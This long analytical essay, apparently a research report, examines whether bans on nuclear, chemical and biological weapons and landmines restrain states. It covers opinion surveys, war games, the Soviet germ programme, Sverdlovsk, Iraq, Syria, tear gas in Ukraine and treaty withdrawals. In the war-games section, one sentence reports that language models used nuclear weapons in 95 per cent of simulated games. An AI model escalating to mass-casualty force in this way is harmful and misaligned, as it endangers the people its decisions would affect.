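American support for nuclear strikes was lower in the surveys of 2023 and 2024 than in some well-known studies from before the invasion. The aversion may have grown, but researchers also changed the enemy, the options or the sample between surveys, and any of these could explain the drop. The surveys give no good evidence that the taboo has weakened among the public in either country. They cannot rule out that leaders have become more willing to use nuclear weapons, because ordinary citizens do not make that decision.

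### Officials, officers and war games

People who work on national security seem to be more cautious than the public. In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran parallel experiments with ordinary Americans and a group of American military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to support nuclear use. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the issue, gave answers closer to the professionals'. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* reports that Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf surveyed British members of parliament and British citizens and found substantial differences between the two groups on both nuclear and chemical strikes.

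Logan's result is reassuring about the people who would be involved in a decision to use nuclear weapons, and it suggests that much of the public's willingness to use them comes from not having thought about the subject. But the professionals may be more reluctant because they better understand how a nuclear war could spread, so the result doesn't show that they have a moral objection.

Officials also respond to what they believe the public wants. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, surveyed British members of parliament, and government employees in policy roles in Britain and the United States. They asked participants about three crises and varied how much public support they said a nuclear strike had. In the first crisis, Iran had carried out a chemical attack. Participants who read that the public favoured a nuclear response were significantly more willing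 to endorse one, and more likely to believe their country would order it.

In the second crisis, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. Here public opinion influenced British officials but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or British members of parliament, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025). Other considerations may matter more than public opinion once a state has broken the taboo. In the third crisis, which involved India and Pakistan, all the groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public strongly supported them.

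These results fit Tannenwald's idea that a norm can restrain leaders who do not share it. But if officials hold back partly because they think the public would be appalled, evidence that the public approves could make them bolder. The Iranian scenario suggests that voters approve most readily when many of their own soldiers are at risk. However, the officials in the experiment were answering a questionnaire, and ordering a real strike would be much harder.

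War games come a little closer to a real decision, because the players have to argue with colleagues and respond to an opponent's moves. Reid Pauly's *Would US Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) draws on the declassified records of 26 games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against enemies that had none. This agrees with the American record in Korea and Vietnam, and it makes luck a less convincing explanation for that record, since the games covered a variety of crises that never happened. (In simulations that Kenneth Payne ran in 2026, language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, which is evidence about the models and not about leaders.)

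Players in a war game know that nobody will die, which might make them more reckless than they would be in a real war, so their reluctance to use nuclear weapons is more impressive. But they were playing in front of colleagues and superiors, and may have wanted to look responsible. That would still be a sign of a norm, because nuclear use can only look irresponsible to people who already disapprove of it.

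The players' stated reasons are harder to interpret than their decisions. Military planners tend to distrust emotional arguments, so a player who thought a nuclear strike was wrong had good reason to object instead that it would alienate allies or achieve little. Players with no moral objection could have made the same points. Replaying the crisis as a game therefore leaves the same ambiguity as the minutes of real meetings about Korea.

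## Do bans on making and keeping weapons hold without inspection?

Governments can make and store weapons in secret, so the restraint that armies showed in using gas may be a poor guide to whether bans on possession hold. The main test is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer germ weapons and has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped write the convention, then violated it on a huge scale until the country collapsed.

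### Why the treaty had no inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons, whatever other countries did. Declassified papers in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) show that his defence secretary had asked for a review that April because he expected growing criticism of chemical and biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist, gave Kissinger studies arguing that germ weapons were risky and of limited use. The president's scientific advisers also recommended giving them up. By 1972 the United States had destroyed its declared stocks, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax.

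Britain had also closed its programme, and it proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union insisted on covering chemical weapons too until March 1971. That spring Kissinger explained to Nixon, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, why the treaty would rely on a complaints procedure instead of inspections. He argued that inspections could work only if they were extraordinarily intrusive, for Americans as well as Russians, and that germ weapons had "questionable utility" anyway. He added that the treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted. In the terms of Downs and his colleagues, the treaty was very shallow for the Americans.

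*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) states that American and Soviet negotiators deleted on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. But Kissinger's memorandum records that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site checks. The treaty that states signed in April 1972 allowed research, and it let them keep germs for protective or peaceful purposes. Judging compliance therefore often means judging intent, as *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* (Issues in Science and Technology) points out. A party that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

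### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid this work. By the late 1960s it was going badly. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites a former scientist in the programme who said the military had considered ending it. Senior officers thought nuclear weapons were far superior. Soviet genetics had also not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed on biologists.

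Genetic engineering revived the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, saw that his country was falling behind Western biologists, who were learning to alter genes. A defector later said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new methods to weapons. He reportedly complained that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side, also wanted a bigger programme. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

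The papers from that decision are still secret. Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who wrote a long history of the programme, relied heavily on scientists who never had clearance for high-level discussions, so their account of the motives is partly a reconstruction. They know much more about what followed. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year if war seemed likely. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

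Zilinskas thinks the generals may have wanted germs to infect the survivors of a nuclear war, to disable airfields and ports without destroying them, or to offset China's much larger population. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles, and the bombers that could deliver the weapons could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. The likely targets were therefore in Europe and China.

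The Soviet Union hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The country already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and dietary supplements, so new laboratories and fermentation plants did not look out of place. Secrecy about the programme's purpose was stricter than for nuclear weapons, because the treaty was about to make the programme illegal, and very few officials were cleared to know about it. American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners between 1990 and 1993 and filled two volumes on Soviet strategy. Zilinskas notes that the word "biological" never appears in them.

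Zilinskas also lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for expanding it, so the lack of inspectors probably made cheating more attractive as well as easier. But secrecy also made the weapons less useful, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, and it is hard to prepare an army to use a weapon that most of its planners have never heard of.

### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

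American intelligence gave the Soviet Union some reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed it false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on messages that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

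It is uncertain how much the deception mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as suggesting that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, after interviewing former officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he has seen, but these date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The false reports could have increased anthrax production without being the reason the Soviet Union violated the treaty.

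Many people lower down probably did believe that the Americans were cheating. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them so, though some found the briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the United States had closed its programme, but military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Without agreed inspections, the Americans could not convincingly prove their innocence, and Soviet officials who wanted the programme had an excuse that was very hard to refute.

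On the American side, a Senate investigation revealed in 1975 that the CIA had violated Nixon's order by keeping small stocks of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler suggests that such revelations helped to motivate the Soviet programme, but this one came more than three years after that programme's expansion began. The revelation is better evidence that a president who gives up a weapon in good faith may not know whether his own agencies have obeyed.

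### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter on a vent, and anthrax spores escaped into the air, killing at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how the news got out. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October. American analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

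The dispute lasted more than a decade. The CIA asked Meselson to examine the evidence, and he doubted the official American explanation, which relied mostly on second-hand reports. His caution was reasonable. The Reagan administration was also accusing Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain", a charge that investigators eventually found unsubstantiated. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet story about Sverdlovsk.

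Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him visit the city in June 1992. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), his team's article, shows that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site, in line with the wind just before the outbreak. Meselson estimated that no more than a gram of anthrax had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive research that the treaty allowed. American weapons specialists thought that pounds of it must have escaped.

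The accident aroused suspicion within months, but it took fifteen years to establish what had happened, and even then scientists disagreed about whether the release itself proved a violation. The accident did not stop the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the local party chief in 1979 and later Russia's president, said that the head of the KGB had ordered the Sverdlovsk production scrapped, but that the work had moved elsewhere. A new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days.

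### Defectors and denials

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. He described a far larger programme than Western governments had imagined, including work on genetically engineered germs. Soviet documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the foreign ministry responded in January 1990 by cautiously proposing to exchange some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict years of Soviet denials, and the foreign ministry backed down.

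The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading letter about the biological weapons programme. Hoffman takes this letter as the first clear sign of what Gorbachev knew, while Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet James Baker with talking points that said the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

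Western leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but the Soviet Union did not close the programme. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that it existed and ordered an end to it. That September Russia promised to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but talks on the visits had collapsed by 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody outside Russia knew whether or when the weapons work had fully stopped. The Russian government has since returned to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

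The discovery achieved so little partly because the Americans had no good way to retaliate. The usual penalty for breaking a self-enforcing agreement is that the other side stops complying too, but the Americans had given up germ weapons as nearly useless and did not want to start making them again. They also had other business with Gorbachev, including the future of Germany, and in 1990 they kept their protests private.

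A defector can reveal a laboratory's purpose, which satellite photographs cannot show. But governments cannot count on a defection, and Pasechnik defected fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Defectors matter even when inspectors are present. Iraq had signed the treaty but not ratified it when it built a germ arsenal in the 1980s. United Nations inspectors spent four years after the Gulf War looking for the programme, and Iraq admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with germs only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan in August 1995.

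### Inspectors proposed and rejected

In the 1990s the parties to the convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, and the talks stopped. The administration argued that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would endanger military and business secrets (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025). According to Wampler, it also worried about its own defensive research. These objections closely resemble those Kissinger raised in 1971. Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction*, a critical account of the decision, stresses that Republicans and Democrats had both broadly supported strengthening the ban since Nixon's time.

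The Soviet case offers some support to both sides. Inspectors at a vaccine factory might have seen only vaccine production, and Syria later showed that a state can hide chemical weapons even under a treaty with inspections. But when American and British experts visited Soviet sites in January 1991, guided by Pasechnik's account, they left more suspicious than before, although their hosts had had months to prepare. Inspections would probably not have exposed the programme on their own, but they would have forced the Soviet Union to hide more and provided evidence for checking defectors' reports.

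In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group, which decides by consensus. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). By the end of August 2026 delegates had at least provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). But the draft leaves verification to another working group, so the convention would still have no inspectors even if delegates agreed on all of it. The United States has questioned wording about legally binding measures, and Iran and Russia have raised other objections. The last session before the group's mandate expires is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention*.

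### The states with no known programme

More than 180 states belong to the convention, and outsiders have found illegal weapons programmes in very few of them. CBW Events gives the ban a major share of the credit. That may well be right, but the record alone cannot show it, because a successful secret programme would leave the same record as compliance. South Africa, a party since 1975, ran a small programme in the 1980s whose details became public only after apartheid ended. Some of the restraint may also have had other causes, since most parties had neither the means nor a reason to build germ weapons, and the United States and Britain gave theirs up before the treaty existed.

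Genetic engineering provides a better test of whether the ban restrained countries. In the 1970s it became possible to design germs that, for instance, resist antibiotics, so countries could no longer safely assume that biological weapons were useless. If they had held back only from lack of interest, several advanced countries should have reconsidered. Only the Soviet Union is known to have done so on a large scale. This is modest evidence that the ban worked, though most of the other countries with the necessary science had less need of biological weapons because they had nuclear weapons or an ally that did.

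The most useful archival evidence would be records of a capable country whose officers asked for germ weapons after 1975 and whose government refused because of the treaty, even though it thought the weapons would work and nobody would find out. If governments instead rejected such requests because the weapons were unreliable, or never received any, lack of interest would be the better explanation for their restraint. Comparing parties with states outside the treaty would help less, because a state that wants germ weapons has a reason not to join.

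### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991–92

As the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union made another set of promises without a treaty or inspections, this time about tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for battlefields and ships. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992.

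Much of what they promised happened quickly. By May 1992 Russia had moved the Soviet tactical weapons in the other republics to its own territory, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. Outside estimates put the Soviet tactical stock at 15,000 to 20,000 weapons in 1991 and Russia's at 1,000 to 2,000 in recent years. But Russia has never published figures that others could check, and American officials have accused it of keeping ground-based missile warheads that it had promised to eliminate.

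Both governments had their own reasons to want the withdrawals. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and neither government wanted thousands of tactical nuclear weapons scattered across new states or in the hands of rebellious officers. Each could also risk the other breaking its promise, because both kept large long-range arsenals. Kissinger had thought the germ weapons ban equally safe in 1971. The difference was that the nuclear promises matched what the Soviet leadership wanted. Russia later came to value tactical weapons more, to compensate for its weaker conventional forces, and without inspections the United States could not prove how much of the promise Russia had kept.

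### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. It has no procedure for inspecting satellites before launch, and radar can track a satellite but can't show what is inside. As far as anyone knows, no state has broken the rule. For most of that time states had little reason to, because a missile on the ground is cheaper and more accurate than a bomb in orbit and can reach its target at any time.

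The Soviet Union came close to violating the treaty when it deployed a missile designed to send a warhead partway round the Earth before bringing it down. The United States decided that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the test missiles carried no nuclear weapons.

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing, but had not yet deployed, a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. A single explosion could disable large numbers of them, so a nuclear weapon in orbit would be useful against satellites in a way that it was not against targets on the ground. The officials pointed to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit with high radiation. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics, which the Americans found implausible. President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear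 weapons in space, but in April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on states not to develop such weapons.

Even if the allegation is true, Russia may not have broken the treaty, which forbids placing the weapon in orbit but not building it on the ground. Intelligence provided a warning before any violation, whereas it lagged years behind the Soviet germ programme. But other governments have to take the American claim largely on trust, and if Russia launched such a satellite and called it scientific, they would have no agreed way to inspect it.

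## What happens to a prohibition after it is broken or abandoned

Governments that break the ban on poison gas usually deny it, and other governments usually condemn them. Price and Tannenwald took Iraq's denials in the 1980s as a sign that the norm still had force, since a government has little reason to lie about conduct that everybody accepts. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, adds that violations will become routine unless somebody upholds the norm when a state violates it. A sceptic can reply that denial and condemnation require no sacrifice, so neither is evidence of whether a government will use gas next time.

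What happens after a breach is better evidence of whether a norm still works than the breach itself. If it does, the violator should stop or cut back once others expose it and should suffer consequences it would rather have avoided, and other states should not copy it.

### Iraq, 1983–88

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983. In March 1984 experts sent by the United Nations (UN) Secretary-General confirmed that it was also using tabun, the German nerve agent, which no army was known to have used in battle before. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not name Iraq until March 1986. Iraq kept using gas after that and became better at it, and in April 1988 its troops used nerve agents in the attack that recaptured the Faw peninsula. Estimates of Iranian gas casualties are in the tens of thousands.

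On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in northern Iraq that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just taken. The attack killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people, mostly civilians. The US State Department suggested that Iran might share the blame. In May the Security Council condemned the use of gas in the war and told both sides to refrain from using it. Iraq gassed Kurdish villages again that August, days after its ceasefire with Iran.

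The Council never imposed sanctions on Iraq for these attacks. The United States criticised them publicly, but it did not want Iran to win. It restored diplomatic relations with Iraq in November 1984 and gave it intelligence on Iranian forces. The US Senate voted for sanctions in September 1988, but they never became law. Some Western countries began to coordinate export controls on chemical weapons ingredients in 1985. A new Iraqi government hanged Saddam Hussein's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid in January 2010, after a court sentenced him to death for the Halabja attack.

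In Iraq and Iran, the lack of a penalty had the effect Price's condition predicts. Iraq repeated its attacks for years, and Iran later admitted that it had developed its own chemical weapons near the end of the war. American investigators concluded after 2003 that Iraq had also dropped sarin on rebels around Karbala in March 1991, weeks after it refrained from using gas against the American-led coalition.

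But the use of gas did not spread widely. Price describes the Syrian attack of August 2013 as the first major deadly gas attack in an armed conflict for some 25 years. The norm therefore survived even though hardly anyone upheld it in the 1980s, which is hard to square with his own argument. He offers part of an explanation, noting that speakers in the Senate's debates about Iraq remarked that even Hitler had not used gas in battle, so it must be particularly bad. Restraint in the Second World War had become a precedent, whatever its causes. The treaty that followed may also help explain why the norm survived.

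### A gas ban with inspectors

Diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a complete ban on chemical weapons for years before Halabja. Iraq's attacks made the work more urgent. In January 1989, representatives of 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol and called for the new treaty to be completed as soon as possible. They did not name Iraq, so that every state would agree.

Other events contributed at least as much to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as Iraq's gas attacks on Iran. The Soviet Union accepted inspections on demand in 1987, as relations with the West improved. In May 1991, soon after the Gulf War, in which coalition troops had carried gas masks for fear of Iraqi attacks, President Bush dropped the American insistence on keeping some stocks and the right to retaliate with them. It is hard to say how much Iraq's attacks on Iran contributed, but they had shown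 that states could ignore a ban on first use with little penalty.

The Convention closes several gaps in the Protocol. States may not make, keep or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, even in reply to a gas attack, and they may not attach reservations to the Convention. A new member must declare its stocks and factories within 30 days, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declaration and watch the destruction. They also visit ordinary chemical plants that handle listed substances.

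These visits depend on what a state has declared. Another member can request a challenge inspection at other sites on short notice. The suspected state cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. No member requested such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. The OPCW can also investigate alleged attacks. Members have destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of them in the United States in July 2023.

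### Syria before and after the inspectors

Syria stayed outside the Convention at first. According to Price, it was one of several Middle Eastern states that claimed a right to keep chemical weapons as a deterrent until the whole region gave up weapons of mass destruction, including Israel's suspected nuclear arsenal.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, an opposition-held area outside Damascus. American intelligence estimated that more than 1,000 people died, according to Arab News' *France issues third arrest warrant against Syria's ex-leader Bashar Assad* (2025). President Obama threatened air strikes. That September, the historian Christopher Capozzola observed that the use of gas had not often brought a military response (Dizikes, 2013, *Historian discusses the longstanding 'taboo' against chemical weapons*).

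The 2013 chemical attack in Syria did not lead to a military strike, because Syria agreed to disarm. On 27 September the Security Council ordered the destruction of Syria's chemical arsenal, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for Syria on 14 October, according to a timeline in The Express Tribune. The declared stock was about 1,300 metric tons, and the last of it left the country on 23 June 2014 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Removal of all declared chemicals from Syria a major achievement*, 2014). Syria faced far heavier consequences for this one attack than Iraq had for years of attacks.

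Syria kept using gas after joining the Convention. A joint UN and OPCW inquiry found that the government had used sarin in April 2017 and chlorine repeatedly, and that the armed group Islamic State had used mustard gas. The inquiry ended in November 2017 after Russia vetoed attempts to extend it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrians Lead Push to Create Global Chemical Weapons Tribunal*. The OPCW's members then set up their own team to identify attackers. Its first report, which Al-Bab (2020) quotes, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in one week of March 2017. Aircraft dropped sarin bombs in two of them, and in the third a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through a hospital roof. The team later blamed the air force for an attack on Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. Its fifth report, from January 2026, concerned a chlorine attack on Kafr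 Zeita in October 2016 that injured 35 named people, according to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service.

The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the sarin attack of April 2017, but the government used gas again at Douma a year later. The United States, Britain and France then bombed several sites, and Douma is still the latest attack that the OPCW has attributed to the government. By then, though, the government was winning the war and had less need of gas.

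The later attacks killed far fewer people than Ghouta, and many involved chlorine, an industrial chemical that any state may legally own. Syria may have been trying to stay below the level that would provoke a serious response, or it may have had little sarin left after handing over its stocks. In either case, the reaction to Ghouta probably limited the killing but did not stop it.

Inspectors had long suspected that Syria was hiding something. Of the 24 questions they had raised about its declaration since 2014, 17 remained open while President Bashar al-Assad was in power, according to the United Nations. They could not search freely, and no government asked for a challenge inspection. Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor opened the sites. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta, according to Arab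 News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, puts the number of rockets and bombs at more than 70. Inspectors also found sarin ingredients and hexamine, a stabiliser that had earlier helped link the government to the attacks.

In June Syria declared another production plant, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July the OPCW restored the voting rights it had taken from Syria in 2021. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such operation they had verified in Syria since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

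The discoveries so far look small beside the 1,300 tons that Syria surrendered, but France told the Council in June that they were only beginning to reveal the hidden programme. Russia objected that the OPCW was assigning blame before a proper investigation (both statements appear in United Nations, *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Inspections removed a large arsenal and raised suspicions that proved correct, but they could not eliminate the whole programme when the government was determined to deceive the inspectors.

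No court has yet punished Assad for chemical attacks. A Damascus court sentenced him to death in his absence in August 2026 for killings, torture and mass detention, but Russia is sheltering him. Just Security's *A Sentence in Damascus and An Accused in Moscow* (2026) mentions no chemical weapons charge. Syria told the Security Council in September that it was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons. In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* (2026), Abdulghany warns prosecutors not to charge anyone unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence.

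### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Convention, and each accuses the other of breaking it. Most of the accusations concern riot-control agents such as CS, the tear gas that American troops used in Vietnam. The Convention allows police to use these agents but bans their use as a method of warfare. The more serious accusations concern chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent now used mainly as a pesticide.

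In 2024 the OPCW confirmed the presence of CS in samples from Ukraine but did not say who had used the gas. In November 2026 it published a report, at Ukraine's request, on one of these incidents, an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024, according to the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. The report contains Ukraine's conclusion that Russian troops were responsible, but the OPCW vouched only for Ukraine's handling of the evidence, as Vivdych (2026) explains in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. Russia's envoy replied that the 79-page report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

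Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026) reports that officials from 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop.

The evidence on chloropicrin comes from governments. The United States accused Russia of using it in May 2024, and the Dutch and German intelligence services did so in July 2025. Russia accuses Ukraine of the same. In July 2026 its envoy said that Russia had given the OPCW information about smoke grenades containing chloropicrin at Ukrainian positions in the Donetsk region, according to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). Fenin (2026) reports in the newspaper Izvestia that Russia hopes OPCW experts will visit in 2027.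 The OPCW's known findings identify CS, not chloropicrin, so outsiders should treat the chloropicrin claims as allegations for now, although the agreement of three Western governments carries some weight.

Even if Russia has used only tear gas, the case matters. Tear gas can drive soldiers out of trenches and into gunfire, which makes it useful in the kind of war Russia is fighting. The ban on gas is also least clear for tear gas, because the same grenade is lawful in policing and banned as a method of warfare. A government can break the ban with tear gas and still claim that it has done nothing like Ghouta.

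### What a denial is worth

When the OPCW blamed Syria for a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib, Syria's foreign ministry called the charge "fabricated" and denied using poison gas in any Syrian town, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. On Price and Tannenwald's reasoning, this response is somewhat encouraging for the prohibition, because Syria did not claim a right to use chlorine and other states did not grant it one. Russia and Ukraine also dispute who used banned chemicals, but neither argues that armies should be free to use them.

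When a government denies breaking a prohibition, the denial shows at most that breaking it still carries some risk. Governments also deny bombing hospitals and torturing prisoners, however often these things happen. Denial protects officials from sanctions and trials even if nobody involved feels any shame. Condemnation by other countries is also weak evidence that the prohibition still matters if they keep trading with the violator or arming it.

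Denials and condemnations can still hurt the governments that make them. Keeping up a denial can make a weapon less useful, as secrecy did with Soviet germ weapons. Condemnation hurts a government when it gives up an ally or a contract over it. The Reagan administration condemned Iraq for using chemical weapons and kept helping it, which is poor evidence of a strong norm. Syria's surrender of 1,300 tons of chemical weapons is much better evidence, although it took a threat of air strikes.

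### Leaving openly

States can also abandon a ban without breaking it. The Ottawa Treaty, which 122 countries signed in December 1997, forbids its parties to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines. The parties report on their own stocks every year, but no inspectorate checks the reports. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty, with Poland's exit the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lithuania had also become the first country to leave the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, in March 2025.

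All five countries border Russia, and all cited the worsening threat. Lithuania argued that it could not give up cluster munitions while Russia was using them in Ukraine. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) study of Finland's decision, points to political changes in the United States and Finland, to Finland's population and economy, and above all to what the war in Ukraine had taught Finnish planners about Russian strategy and tactics. Mines are also a cheap way to defend Finland's very long border. Finland now plans to buy a million of them for €100 million, or about €100 each, with production starting in 2028, according to Zaghloul (2026), *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*.

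Devereaux's theory that states give up only weapons they can spare fits these events well. Finland's neighbours across the Baltic had gone without mines while Russia seemed a distant danger, and changed their minds when the danger seemed closer. Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Poland never joined the cluster munitions ban.

A defender of the treaties can answer that the five followed the rules by giving six months' notice and waiting for it to run out. Ukraine also looked for a legal way to set the Ottawa Treaty aside, which suggests that it still cares about the rule. The treaty does not allow a withdrawal to take effect while the departing state is at war, so Ukraine says that it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this either.

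The five countries that wanted landmines back formally left the mine ban treaty, but this is only weak evidence that they felt bound by it, because they had little to gain from cheating. An invader has to know about a minefield to be deterred by it, and parliaments had to approve the spending. The Soviet Union, which could not have defended germ weapons in public, stayed in the biological weapons convention and cheated. Whether a state leaves or cheats probably depends a good deal on how much stigma the weapon carries. The five countries did not announce that they were leaving the chemical or biological conventions, though they faced the same enemy. Stigma may be the reason, or they may have had no interest in those weapons.

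Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the Ottawa Treaty. Fear of Russia evidently made withdrawal much more likely, but not inevitable. Open withdrawal is also less dangerous for the remaining parties than secret cheating, since it gives them at least six months to adjust.

### Repetition, imitation and penalties

The table compares what followed in each case.

| Case | Did it continue after exposure? | Did others do the same? | What did it cost? |
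|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1983–88 | Yes, for more than four years | Iran developed its own gas | No UN sanctions for gas; one senior official hanged in 2010 |
| Syria, 2013–18 | Yes, though no later attack was as deadly as Ghouta | Islamic State used mustard gas | Declared stocks; air strikes in 2017 and 2018; OPCW voting rights from 2021 to 2026 |
| Tear gas in Ukraine | Ukraine says so; Russia denies any use | Russia accuses Ukraine | Western sanctions on some Russian units and officials |
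| Landmine treaty exits, 2025–26 | No breach to expose | Five neighbours within a few months | Mostly criticism |

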